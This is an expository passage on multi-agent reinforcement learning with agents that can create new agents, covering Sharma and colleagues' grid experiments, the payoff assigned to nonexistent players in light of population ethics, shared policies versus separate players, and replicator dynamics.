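In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of prey (20, 40, 60 or 80) on a 25 × 25 grid. They trained fixed teams of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 predators and one team that could grow from 2 to 10, all with VDN and the size-inverse payoff. For a fair comparison, they deducted 10 points from each fixed team for every member beyond the second.

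Small fixed teams did nearly as well as possible when prey were scarce but couldn't take advantage of more prey. Large ones did badly when prey were scarce and improved as prey became plentiful. The growing team created more predators when there were more prey and was competitive with the best fixed team at each level of prey. It had to learn when to grow as well as how to hunt, whereas the fixed teams faced the charge only after training.

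The growing team had some help. Its members could see how many prey and predators there were. Training runs also began with teams of random size under a random cap, because agents that explored without such help often got stuck in teams with far too few or too many members.

### Choosing the right newcomer

In the food-collecting task, agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Two agents of levels 1 and 2 face items of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there can be at most four agents. A new agent costs 1 and has the same level as its parent.

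| New agent | Combined level of the team | Items within reach | Sum of their levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| one of level 1 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| one of level 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 14 |

The best plan is for the level-2 agent to create exactly one new agent, since a fourth agent would only reduce the team's payoff. PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned this plan. IQL came close, with more variation between runs. The agents thus learned which of them should create new agents and how many the team needed.

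PuddleBridge tests whether an agent can learn to create a partner only when it needs one, which is when the gate is closed. The team receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, split equally among its members. Creating an agent carries a penalty of 1, and each living agent receives a penalty of 0.1 per step. If the gate is open, a partner would add penalties and take half the reward. An agent that stays alone when the gate is closed loses 10 over the full 100 steps, whereas two agents can cross the puddles by climbing over each other.

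Sharma and colleagues trained the agents with VDN and gave each its own policy, so a newcomer was not a copy of its parent. The agents quickly learned to go alone through an open gate. They took longer to learn the puddle crossing, and once they had, they still didn't create a partner when the gate was open.

In both tasks, the right newcomer raises both the total return and the return per member. With the level-2 newcomer, for instance, the food per agent rises from 2.5 to about 4.7. These experiments show that agents can learn when a newcomer is useful, but only the predator-prey task with the size-inverse payoff tests what happens when the two standards conflict.

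The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Five runs are enough to show that agents can learn these behaviours and to reveal large, consistent differences between methods, but too few to rule out occasional failures. A problem that affects one run in five would be missing from all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Testing each policy in 1,000 episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't add training runs.

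The small grids also leave out much of what makes creating players difficult elsewhere. New players have trained alongside their creators or use the same policy, so nobody has to raise or teach them. A company that spins off a division can't assume the new firm will need no teaching.

### The payoff of a player who doesn't exist

An absent player earns 0 in the fluid game's conversion to a fixed list of players. For a fixed team, adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision, so the choice of zero doesn't matter. It does matter when a team chooses its size by its total return. Suppose we add 1 to the daily payoff of each living gatherer but leave an absent one at 0. A lone gatherer now earns 2.2, and two who split the yield earn 1.24 each, or 2.48 together. Creating the second gatherer now gives the higher total, although nothing about the patch has changed.

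Economists and philosophers who study population size make this choice explicitly. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount α from each person's welfare before summing, so a new person who affects nobody else improves the total only if their welfare exceeds α. With α = 0, this is the ordinary total. In the gatherers' game with 5 units of food each, a second gatherer raises the ordinary total by 0.56, so creating it is worthwhile only if α is below 0.56. Adding 1 to every living gatherer's payoff has the same effect as setting α to −1.

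In *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006) look for a standard that doesn't require adding up different people's welfare. Under the usual one, Pareto efficiency, an outcome is efficient if no other is better for someone and worse for nobody. But this comparison is undefined when different people exist in the two outcomes. They therefore list all potential children and offer two versions. P-efficiency includes everyone on the list, so it needs a utility for never being born, while A-efficiency compares only people alive in both outcomes.

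Suppose the utility of an absent gatherer is 0.

| Food for each of two gatherers | P-efficiency | A-efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | neither population size is better | one gatherer is better |
| 5 | neither is better | one gatherer is better |
| 6 | two gatherers are better | neither is better |

With 3 or 5 units each, adding the second gatherer hurts the first and removing the second gatherer hurts the second, so P-efficiency allows either outcome. A-efficiency considers only the first gatherer, who exists in both outcomes, so it rules out the larger population. It avoids assigning a payoff to the unborn, but its comparisons can form a cycle because each may involve a different group of people.

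Assigning zero to nonexistence doesn't affect equilibrium as long as agents only ever join and each cares only about its own return. But equilibrium doesn't determine whether creating a player is good for that player. The Nash condition doesn't constrain the policy of a player who is never created. Sequential equilibrium requires that player to act sensibly if it is created, but doesn't require creation to benefit it. For example, an agent created in PuddleBridge loses 0.1 per step whether or not it reaches the goal. Even its best available policy may earn it less than the 0 it would have had if it didn't exist. A modeller who cares whether creation benefits the created player has to include that in the creator's reward or in the standard for judging the whole group.

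### Is a copy a separate player?

Sharma and colleagues treat a new agent as another decision maker because it acts on its own observations, even though it uses the same policy as its parent in most of their experiments. They contrast this with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II and can create new units during a game. One central policy controls all of AlphaStar's units, so a new unit adds to what that policy controls without adding a player.

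This fits the definition of a POSG. But the Nash condition requires that no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others' policies stay fixed, and when a parent and its copy share a policy, changing the parent's also changes the copy's.

This affects the value of a second gatherer. Suppose the two split the yield and each goes with probability q after a good signal. Each then earns 0.5q(2.4 − 1.92q) on average.

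- **One shared policy:** the best choice is q = 0.625, which earns each gatherer 0.375 and the pair 0.75.
- **Separate policies and rewards:** at q = 0.625, either gatherer could raise its own payoff to 0.6 by always following its signal. If both do so, each earns only 0.24.

A creator should therefore expect a payoff of 0.375 if it thinks its copy will hold back whenever the creator does, or 0.24 if it thinks the copy will act as an independent rival. Both are less than the 1.2 it earns alone.

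The distinction matters less if all players have the same payoff. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider interchangeable players who share a policy. They prove that if no small change to the shared policy would improve the result, no single player can improve it by switching to any other policy. This is why q = 0.625 was an equilibrium when the gatherers pooled their harvest, although it isn't one when each keeps its own.

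Two players may still do better by changing their policies together. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, two identical taxis can each serve one of two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. The best shared policy is for each to toss a coin, which earns the team 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, but they would earn 2 if one always served the first group and the other the second.

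Two copies that need exactly one helper may both create one or both wait for the other. Sharma and colleagues' agents can avoid this because each observes its own number, so under a shared policy, agent 1 can create the helper while agent 2 waits. The agents are copies in that they run the same program, but they don't have to behave alike.

### Reproduction without a decision

In evolutionary game theory, a player's payoff determines how fast it reproduces. Nobody has to decide whether a new player is worthwhile. The standard model is the replicator equation, which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) presents for large populations:

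dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

Here xᵢ is the fraction of the population of type i, πᵢ is that type's payoff, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. A type becomes more common if its payoff is above average.

*Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017) points out that the equation describes only relative frequencies. Suppose two equally common types grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day. The first type's share initially rises by 0.05 a day. If disease lowers both rates by 0.4, the share rises just as fast, but the population is dying out. The paper therefore also tracks the number of individuals, and the population in its model can disappear.

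Sharma and colleagues make reproduction an action, so an agent can refuse to create another even when it is doing well. But because their agents can't die, a predator created by mistake remains until the end. The experiments therefore show teams growing to suit the amount of prey, but not shrinking when prey become scarce. Sharma and colleagues leave adding death to future work.

If agents could choose to die, an agent stuck alone behind PuddleBridge's closed gate would do so, because it loses 0.1 per step and an absent agent earns 0. The modeller would also have to decide whether an agent benefits from what happens after its death. It doesn't in Claisse and colleagues' games, but in the teams that Cohen and colleagues studied, it shares in whatever the survivors earn.

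Abrantes and colleagues give a dying agent a final reward based on how many relatives it has at each future step, with later steps counting for less. Their agents move around a grid, eat and attack one another. An agent of fertile age reproduces automatically once it has stored enough food. In the version where children are exact copies, agents first learned to attack everyone. They later learned to spare their relatives, and lives became longer. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began letting younger relatives kill them and take some of their food. The population grew, and the average life became shorter.
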